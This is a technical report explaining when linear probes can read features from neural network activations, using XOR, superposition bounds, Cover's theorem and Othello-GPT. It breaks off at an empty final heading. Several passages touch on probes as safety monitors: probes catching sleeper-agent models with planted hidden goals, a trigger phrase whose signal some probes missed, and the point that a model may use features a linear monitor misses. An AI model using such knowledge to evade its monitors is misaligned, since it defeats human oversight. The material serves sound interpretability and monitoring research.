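# Can linear probes recover features that a neural network encodes nonlinearly?

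## What is a linear probe, and when is a feature nonlinearly encoded?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity reveals a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion, a sentence is in French, or a statement is true. The probe takes the numbers that the network computes at one point, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the probe's weights without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced these classifiers under the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

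A linear probe's weighted sum can only detect a property that separates along a single direction. The standard example of a property that doesn't is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true. This limitation matters in practice because AI developers have begun to monitor their models with probes, some of which are linear.

### What a probe reads

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers h, called activations, with one entry per neuron. Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer computes an update to that vector, based partly on the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and most probes of language models take its value at one layer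 and one token as input.

The choice of token can determine what the probe detects. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2 models process simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, position by position, and checked whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. Activations at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation, had a strong effect, so they probed there. When they used the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

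### Fitting and testing a probe

To train a linear probe, one runs each labelled input through the network, stores the activation vector h from the chosen layer and token, and pairs it with the label y, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. One then fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on a random 80% and also tested them on whole datasets with different topics and sentence structures. Held-out data matter because a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has only 354 statements, while a single activation vector in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 5,120 entries, each of which gets its own weight in the probe.

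The most common way to fit the weights is logistic regression. The probe outputs a probability

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

with w the vector of weights and b a constant that shifts the threshold. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is near zero when p is close to the right label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong one. Alain and Bengio point out that minimizing this loss is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The points where p = 0.5 form a flat surface, w·h + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it. In a typical current recipe, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) takes the activation at the final token, subtracts the mean activation, drops b, trains the probe for 1,000 steps on 70% of the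 data and tests it on the other 30%.

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its direction w is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing and show why its direction can differ from the one logistic regression gives.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and truth t and an unrelated feature f are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Truth shifts the activations along (1, 0) and f shifts them along (0.5, 1), so h = (t + 0.5f, f). The average activation is (1, 0) over true statements and (−1, 0) over false ones, because f averages to zero in both groups. The difference of means therefore points along the truth direction. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In this example, that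 boundary's weight vector w is proportional to (1, −0.5), which removes f and gives w·h = t. Both probes classify every point correctly, but their directions are about 27 degrees apart.

The gap matters when someone uses the direction to change the network's behaviour. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activations changes t from −1 to +1 and leaves f alone, whereas moving them along (1, −0.5) changes f too. Marks and Tegmark tested this kind of intervention and scored its effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, though the probes had very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.55 and 0.58,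 so the difference-of-means direction had a much smaller advantage there.

Accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold, so many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, linear probes scored above 0.99 at predicting when models with a deliberately planted hidden goal would act on it. Even a probe with an AUROC that high can raise too many false alarms when positives are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges produces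 about a hundred false alarms for each harmful exchange.

### Decodable, represented, used

If a linear probe predicts a feature accurately on held-out data, the feature is *linearly decodable*. The claims that the network represents the feature linearly and that it uses the feature each need separate evidence, though writers often infer them from decodability.

Decodability concerns only the readout. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a given model, location in that model, feature and distribution of inputs, and changing any of these may change whether the feature is decodable. The feature is decodable if some choice of weights and threshold keeps the average error within a stated tolerance.

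A feature is *linearly represented* if the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of one feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its vector. A linear probe cannot always recover a feature represented this way. For example, suppose a single neuron represents two features, at most one of which is present at a time. The first adds 1 to the neuron's activation and the second adds 2, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. A linear probe cannot reliably detect the first feature, because no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. A nonlinear probe that checks whether the activation is between 0.5 and 1.5 detects it without error.

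Real layers have thousands of neurons, but researchers widely suspect that they hold many more features than neurons, which is called superposition. The features' vectors then overlap, and a probe for one feature picks up interference from the others. Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons a layer needs for its features to be recoverable. If at most k of m features are present at once, a nonlinear method needs on the order of k log(m/k) neurons to recover them all. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows almost as fast as the square of k. A similar bound holds even if each probe only has to detect whether its feature is present.

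Decoding a feature with a linear probe does not show that the network learned to represent it, either. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights. The probes' error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% after the random layers, because those layers transformed the pixels in a way that made the digits easier to separate linearly.

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented this way, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong version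 much more speculative. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

Lee and colleagues state the strong form as a claim about *all* features, so a single counterexample refutes it, and they list several. A few counterexamples would not refute Smith's claim about the "vast majority" of features. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is too hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". They prefer to test one feature at a time, in a specific model, layer and dataset. This is also more useful for anyone who wants to build a lie detector, since a linear direction for sentiment doesn't guarantee that there is one for lying.

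Testing whether a network *uses* a feature requires changing the activations and seeing how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model that they instructed to answer deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They then ranked the directions twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 directions. Removing shared directions flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing a set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

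*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a larger gap in small transformers trained to close nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but deleting the directions it relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, further interventions indicated that the deleted directions do help determine where the model attends. A deletion that leaves accuracy unchanged shows only that the network can do without the feature at the place where it was removed, not that the feature plays no part. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same mismatch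 in a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, where a word's category was often readable but the directions found had only weak control over the model's predictions.

A network can also use information that a probe fails to decode. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which a trigger phrase switches the output to French. From layer 17 to layer 26, probes trained to tell ordinary French from ordinary English did not classify the triggered text as French, although ablations showed that the signal was causally active in those layers. The proposed explanation is that the signal had moved into directions orthogonal to the usual French–English direction. That would still be a linear encoding, and a probe trained on triggered text might find it easily.

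### When a linear probe fails

A feature is *nonlinearly encoded*, at a given layer and on a given dataset, if some classifier can predict it accurately from the activations on held-out data but no linear probe can. The trigger shows why the definition has to specify the dataset. How the feature is defined matters just as much. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

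A linear probe can fail to recover a feature from a network's early layers but succeed in later ones. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict each picture's category from the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The later layers can't contain more information about the picture, since everything they compute comes from the earlier ones, so the error fell because the information was in a form that a linear probe could use better. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code, which contains all the information a person needs to know to run away, but in a form they can't use.

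By the definition above, raw pixels "nonlinearly encode" the lion and nearly everything else in the picture. If a very flexible classifier recovers a feature, that may be more informative about the classifier than about the network. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent from those activations or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) leaves both possibilities open for truth, which linear probes detect best in the middle layers of small language models and less well in later layers. To help distinguish the two, researchers can try a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a study of models that process speech, MLP probes for information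 carried by the voice rather than the words scored on average one percentage point lower than linear probes across 19 layers, and their largest gain was 0.4 points. Where linear probes had low accuracy in that study, the activations probably retained little of this information, though another kind of nonlinear probe could in principle still find some.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would succeed. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and an MLP probe reached 0.76, so some of the signal was present but nonlinear. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the MLP probes deteriorated more than the linear ones at high reasoning, which suggests that the signal itself had become harder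 to extract.

Which reading is right matters for safety monitoring. Probes are useful as monitors because the model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed. These probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, uses linear probes for part of its screening. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One should rule out such problems with the training data before drawing conclusions about the encoding.

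If the activations don't contain the information, no classifier trained on them can recover it, and the monitor has to use another layer, another token or the model's output. If the information is nonlinearly encoded, a nonlinear probe can recover it. But the network's later layers are also nonlinear and receive the same activations, so the model could use the feature even when a linear monitor fails to detect it.

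## Which features can no linear probe read?

No linear probe can read a feature when no flat boundary separates its positive and negative examples in activation space. Collecting more data or fitting the weights differently does not help. Exclusive-or is the smallest example, and proving that no linear probe can read it takes only four inequalities.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂, each of which is +1 if the input has a certain property and −1 if it doesn't. The positive examples of XOR then sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the negative ones at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would have to satisfy

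w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 on the positives,

w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 on the negatives.

Adding the two inequalities for the positive points cancels the weights and leaves 2b > 0, and adding the two for the negative points leaves 2b < 0. No value of b satisfies both, so no linear probe classifies all four points correctly.

A drawing shows the same thing. The four points are the corners of a square, with the positives on one diagonal and the negatives on the other. If a straight line separated them, every point between the two positives would be on the positive side, and every point between the two negatives would be on the negative side. The centre of the square is between both pairs, so it would have to be on both sides. The course chapter *Linear Separability* gives the general criterion that a flat boundary separates two finite sets of points exactly when their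 convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, do not overlap.

A line can classify at most three of the four XOR corners correctly. For example, the rule "true unless x₁ + x₂ > 1" is wrong only on (−1, −1), which gives 75% accuracy if the four corners are equally common. More neurons don't help if they only carry unrelated information. Suppose the activations are x₁u + x₂v plus a remainder that is independent of x₁ and x₂. For any fixed remainder, the probe's output is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant, so it still gets at most three corners right, and its average accuracy over all remainders can't exceed 75%. A probe therefore has to beat 75% on balanced data, not 50%, to show that a network makes an XOR linearly decodable.

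The baseline for AUROC is different, at exactly 0.5 for any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Any such sum gives the two positive corners opposite scores, and does the same for the two negative corners. So for each pair in which the positive example scores higher than the negative one, there is a mirror-image pair in which it scores lower.

Both baselines assume balanced data. In general, the best line misclassifies only the rarest of the four combinations of the two properties. If two independent properties are each present in 10% of inputs, they occur together in 1%. A probe that detects "at least one of the two" then predicts their XOR with 99% accuracy, so a high score on such a dataset is not evidence that the network computes XOR.

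Logistic regression does not find even the 75% solution, except by accident. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is the average of (p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability, y the label and h the activation vector. At zero weights, p is 0.5 for every input, so each positive example contributes −h/2 and each negative example contributes h/2. The activations sum to zero within each class, so the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it, and the fitted probe outputs 0.5 for every input. A difference-of-means probe fails in the same way, because both classes have their mean at the origin.

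Real samples are never perfectly balanced, so in practice the weights are tiny rather than zero, and small sampling imbalances determine the accuracy. The fitted probe gets 75% on balanced test data if (1, 1) is slightly too rare in the training data, and 25% if (1, 1) is slightly too common.

A third neuron whose activation is the product x₁x₂ makes XOR linearly readable. The product is −1 for the positives, whose signs differ, and +1 for the negatives, whose signs agree, so the plane at height zero separates them. A probe with weights (0, 0, −1) and no constant classifies every point correctly. The four points are now the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest, so all 16 ways to label the points are linearly readable. In the flat square, only 14 were, because XOR and its opposite were not.

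### Magnitudes and circles

A network could also store a feature in the absolute value of a projection. Let s = u·h be the projection of the activations h onto a direction u, and let the feature be true when |s| < 1. If true examples occur at s = 0 and false ones at both s = −2 and s = 2, a probe that predicts true when ws + b > 0 would need −2w + b < 0 and 2w + b < 0. Adding these gives b < 0, but the true examples require b > 0. In the earlier case of one neuron that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, with a feature present only at 1, the true value also lies between two false ones.

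If half the examples are true and the false ones are split evenly between the two sides, the best threshold again gets 75% accuracy, and the AUROC is again 0.5. But if 90% of the false examples are on the positive side, a single threshold gets 95%. So a lopsided dataset can make a magnitude code look like an ordinary linear feature until the probe is tested on inputs from the other side.

Adding s² as a coordinate solves this. The points then lie on a parabola, and the horizontal line s² = 1 separates the bottom of the curve from its two arms. In terms of the activations, s² is the sum of uᵢuⱼhᵢhⱼ over all pairs of neurons i and j, so a probe that takes a weighted sum of products of pairs can compute it. A neural network with two hidden ReLU neurons can make the same separation using |s|, which is greater than 1 exactly when s² is. A ReLU neuron leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns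 negative ones into zero, so |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

Linear probes can read some features from a circular code but not others. Suppose the activations encode a position θ on a circle as (cos θ, sin θ). A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can read any feature that is true on a single unbroken arc. For the arc within an angle δ of the position φ, the probe uses the weights (cos φ, sin φ) and the threshold cos δ. The weighted sum is cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ), which exceeds cos δ exactly on that arc.

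If a network places the days of the week around a circle, a linear probe can read only sets of days that form an unbroken arc. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that a single day such as Monday is linearly separable even if the concept as a whole is not one-dimensional. The weekend is also readable, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. "Tuesday or Friday" is not, because other days lie between them in both directions. Of the 128 possible sets of days, 44 are unbroken arcs, counting the empty set and the whole week.

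A feature that is true on two opposite arcs of a circle and false on the two arcs between them fails for the same reason as XOR. Every point has a point with the same label directly opposite, so true pairs and false pairs both have their midpoint at the centre. XOR is a special case, since the corners (±1, ±1) lie on a circle at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, with the positives at 135° and 315°. Adding the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ makes opposite arcs readable by a linear probe, because these coordinates go round twice while θ goes round once and so bring opposite points together. Both are built from squares and products of cos θ and sin θ, and on the four corners sin 2θ equals x₁x₂.

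Even a quadratic probe, which can use products of pairs of coordinates, cannot read "the hour is even" from a position on a clock face. The feature changes value twelve times around the circle, so a probe needs a coordinate such as cos 6θ, which is a polynomial of degree six in the original coordinates.

### What the activations have to contain

These cases follow the rule that a linear probe can recover a nonlinear function of some underlying features only if a weighted sum of the activations approximates that function closely enough. If the function takes the values +1 and −1, a probe classifies every input correctly when its output, a weighted sum plus a constant, always differs from the function by less than 1, because an error that small can't change the sign.

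For two features, every yes-or-no function is a weighted sum of a constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. "Both are present" (AND) equals (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/2. If the product is missing from the activations, the probe can still compute the other terms. Its error is then x₁x₂/2, which is always 0.5 in size, too small to change the sign of the result. AND is therefore linearly readable although it is not a linear function. XOR equals −x₁x₂, so without the product the probe cannot compute any part of it.

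The proof also extends to more features. The XOR of three features, which is true when an odd number of them are present, depends only on the product x₁x₂x₃. Within each class, each feature and each product of two features averages to zero. Adding up the inequalities for either a linear or a quadratic probe therefore again forces b to be both positive and negative, so neither probe can read the XOR.

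Rotating, stretching or otherwise linearly transforming the activations makes no difference, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the originals. A linear probe can read XOR only if a nonlinear step comes first, either in the network or in the probe. The network does not have to be trained to do this, since even a layer with random weights can produce something close to a product. If the product appears in the activations at a hundredth of the size of x₁ and x₂, the probe can give it a hundred times the weight, provided that the noise along that direction is even smaller.

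Whether a linear probe can read a feature therefore depends on what else the layer computes as well as on the feature's definition. Trained networks do contain some magnitude and circular codes, but the same layer may also hold the extra coordinates that make them linearly readable.

### Why a perfect fit on the training data proves little

All of this assumes unlimited data. On a small training set, a linear probe can fit XOR perfectly, along with any other labeling. The relevant result is a counting theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof.

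Take n points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which one can do in 2ⁿ ways. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, d) be the number of labellings that some plane through the origin separates. Now add one more point. If one of the planes that separate a given labelling passes through the new point, one can tilt it slightly either way, so the new point can take either label. Otherwise only one label works. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the labellings for which this is possible number C(n, d − 1). This gives

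C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1),

and repeating the step down to a single point gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [the number of ways to choose at most d − 1 things out of n − 1].

For n up to d, this covers every possible choice, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ and all labellings are separable. For n = 2d, it covers exactly half, so half of all labellings are separable. A constant b gives a probe one more dimension (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). The four corners of the square therefore count as points in three dimensions, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the number found above. For the seven days on a circle, it gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 separable labellings.

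In high dimensions, the share of random labellings that are linearly separable falls abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as the number of points grows. In an earlier report on the same work, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) describes 2d, or two examples per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. With the 5,120 activations of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, over 99% of random labellings are separable for 10,000 points, but fewer than 1% are for 10,500.

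Probing datasets are often much smaller than that. Suppose we train a probe for the XOR of two features on 2,400 statements, which is fewer than the number of activation dimensions. If the activations contain the two features and unrelated variation but not the features' product, the probe can still reach 100% accuracy on the training set. Its expected accuracy on new balanced data is at most 75%, so only held-out accuracy is evidence about the encoding.

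The theorem also implies that a perfect fit to the training data does not by itself determine the label of a new example. Adding one point to the 2,400 training points gives 2,401, still fewer than 5,120, so probes that fit the training data perfectly can label the new point either positive or negative. Cover concluded in 1965 that this ambiguity is likely unless the number of training examples, n, exceeds the capacity of 2d. Above that, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is roughly d/(n − d), which falls to 10% only at n = 11d, or about 56,000 examples here.

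Yet probes trained on a few thousand statements often do well on new ones. Cover's calculation treats every separable labelling as equally likely. He noted that it ignores how examples of the same category tend to cluster and how training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. A linear feature that the network encodes strongly gives the probe both of these advantages, which coin-flip labels don't provide.

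The assumption of general position is also doubtful for real data. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that it usually fails when data lie on a low-dimensional structure. They split such data into components and show that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans, rather than twice the dimension of the surrounding space. If activations for simple statements about cities spanned only 500 dimensions, a linear probe could almost never fit 2,400 random labels. In practice, small variation in the remaining dimensions probably makes an exact fit possible, though a penalty on large weights makes the probe rely less on that variation.

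The products of coordinates that let a nonlinear probe read XOR also let it memorise random labels on far more examples than a linear probe can. Cover extended the theorem to curved boundaries by counting these products as additional coordinates. A full quadratic probe on 5,120 activations has about 13.1 million weights, so it could fit random labels on up to 26 million examples in general position.

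### Features that a network stores linearly but a probe can't read

In the examples so far, the feature was a nonlinear function of what the activations encoded. But superposition can also keep a linear probe from reading a linearly represented feature, because the vectors of other features interfere.

Take the sum h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ again, with each value zⱼ equal to 1 or 0. A probe for feature i with weights bᵢ then computes

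bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

The first part is the signal, which we can scale so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, and the rest is interference. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, we can remove the interference by choosing bᵢ perpendicular to all the other vectors. With more features than neurons, the vectors can't be linearly independent, so we can't do this for every feature.

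The damage from interference depends on which features occur together. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. If 50 other features are present and their overlaps with the probe have random signs, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √50 × 0.014 = 0.1. A threshold at 0.5 will nearly always work. But if the layer stores a million features, an input could contain the 50 whose vectors overlap most with the probe. Each would then contribute nearly 0.06 with the same sign, for a total of about 2.9, and the probe would give a positive result even though its feature is absent.

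To exclude such cases for every combination of k features, the overlaps must stay below roughly 1/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, so the number of dimensions d has to grow as k². Garg and colleagues show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for random directions. Their lower bound, given earlier, shows that no other choice of vectors and probes does much better.

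The proof of the lower bound starts from a table with one row per probe and one column per feature, whose entries are the products bᵢ·aⱼ and whose diagonal entries are 1. Since the vectors have d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features. If d is too small, each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than 1/k. Turán's theorem then implies that there are so many interfering pairs that some probe has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of those push the reading in the same direction, and together they shift it by more than 1, the amount the feature itself contributes.

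A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by searching for the smallest set of features that together explain the whole activation vector, instead of measuring each feature separately. A simple version picks the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution and repeats, so that features it has already found stop interfering with the rest. Garg and colleagues cite a method called basis pursuit, which takes all the feature values that reproduce h exactly and chooses the ones with the smallest total size. With suitable vectors, basis pursuit needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.

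For m = 1,000,000 features with k = 50 present at once, k log(m/k) is about 500 and (k²/log k) log(m/k) is about 6,300, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors. The version of the theorem for yes-or-no features covers this case, since it requires only that k be less than √m, which is 1,000. The version for graded values applies at these sizes only with an error tolerance above 0.79. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, do the same calculation with 100 active features and get 920 and 20,000. They note that a typical layer width of 4,096 lies between the two.

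These results don't establish that real language models contain many features that nonlinear methods can read and linear probes can't. The formulas leave out constants, so comparing them with the width of an actual layer is not very informative. The lower bound is also for probes that must be right on every combination of k features, including the 50 worst ones in the example above, which may never occur together in real text.

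Vompa does not require the probes to work for every combination of active features. If the combination is fixed before the feature vectors are drawn at random, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every feature correctly with high probability, so the dependence on k is linear again. With the constants included, no noise, a tolerated error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 7,600 dimensions for the million-feature example. The corresponding calculation from Garg and colleagues' random construction, which covers every combination, gives about 550,000. Fewer dimensions might be enough in either case, but the two figures suggest that most of the 550,000 are needed only for rare combinations. Vompa assumes that feature directions are uniformly random and calls the connection to actual language models speculative.

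If that is right, a linear probe may work well on familiar inputs and fail when familiar features appear in a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this case with synthetic data. They train on inputs that combine features 1 and 2 and inputs that combine 2 and 3, then test on inputs that combine 1 and 3. A linear probe can be perfect on the training combinations and fail on the new one, because a boundary that is flat in terms of the features can become curved when the features are compressed into a layer with fewer dimensions.

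The choice of score can also make such features look less accessible than they are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear from non-linear superposition by whether a linear decoder can reproduce a feature's *value* to a given accuracy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the distinction with two features that share one neuron, whose activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction of f₁ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. ReLU(h) explains nearly all of it when p is small, since it is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. By the value-based definition, the features are therefore in non-linear superposition. But a linear probe as defined in this report also has a threshold, and the rule "h > 0.5" detects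 f₁ with an accuracy of 1 − p², or 99.75% if p is 0.05. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that applying a ReLU or any other increasing function to a weighted sum does not let it classify anything that a threshold on the sum couldn't.

When both of those features are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three features whose vectors are 120° apart in a plane and add up to zero. An input with all three features therefore produces the same activations as an input with none, and no decoder can tell them apart. With the threshold at 0.25, linear probes read all the other combinations correctly, so a nonlinear probe would do no better.

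Even where the information is present, a nonlinear decoder of the kind in these theorems needs the vectors of all the features that might interfere, not just labelled examples of one feature. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true vectors, an algorithm that searched for the active features separately for each input recovered them almost perfectly at every scale tested, including in new combinations. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of data learned vectors that pointed in substantially wrong directions, and the search algorithm recovered the features less well with those vectors than with the true ones.

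## Do trained networks encode features nonlinearly?

Some trained networks encode features nonlinearly. The clearest example comes from small recurrent networks, and linear probes can recover much of the information in other supposed examples. Whether a feature counts as nonlinearly encoded can also depend on how we describe it. The best-known case is a network trained on a board game.

### Black and white, mine and yours

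In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token, to predict a legal next move. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games, without the rules or the state of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

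Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% on a network with random weights. Small MLP probes brought the error down to 1.7%, but on the random network their error was still about 25%. Since a random network also preserves some information about the moves, that high error indicates that the MLP probes weren't simply working out the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

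The linear probes had probably learned little more than which squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76.5% of the time. The best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, so if it made no mistakes about which squares were empty, it got the colour of about 57% of the discs right.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. These probes were 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer and 99.6% accurate at the best one. With the black and white labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% and MLP probes at most 98.7%.

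The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so its colour is the product mt, with +1 meaning black. If the activations encode m and t linearly but not their product, a linear probe cannot read colour. On balanced data, logistic regression then does no better than guessing, which fits the near-chance accuracy on colour.

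The failure also depends on the dataset mixing the two players' turns. If we train and test the probe only on positions where Black is about to move, then t is always +1, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, and a linear probe can read colour as accurately as ownership.

Some evidence suggests that the model itself uses ownership. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. They also edited the model's activations by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. However, Li and colleagues had already reached 0.12 by adjusting the activations in small steps until the output of an MLP probe for black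 and white matched the altered board. Successful control therefore doesn't establish which description is right, though adding one vector is simpler. Ownership is linearly readable even in a model with a single layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

Nanda and colleagues imagine, as an analogy, a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

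That is a reasonable view for someone who wants to understand the network, but someone who builds a monitor needs to detect a particular feature, and that feature, like colour in Othello, may not be linear. Knowing that a different feature is linear helps only if they can identify it and convert it into the one they need. This is easy in Othello, because anyone can see whose turn it is.

### Circles and helices

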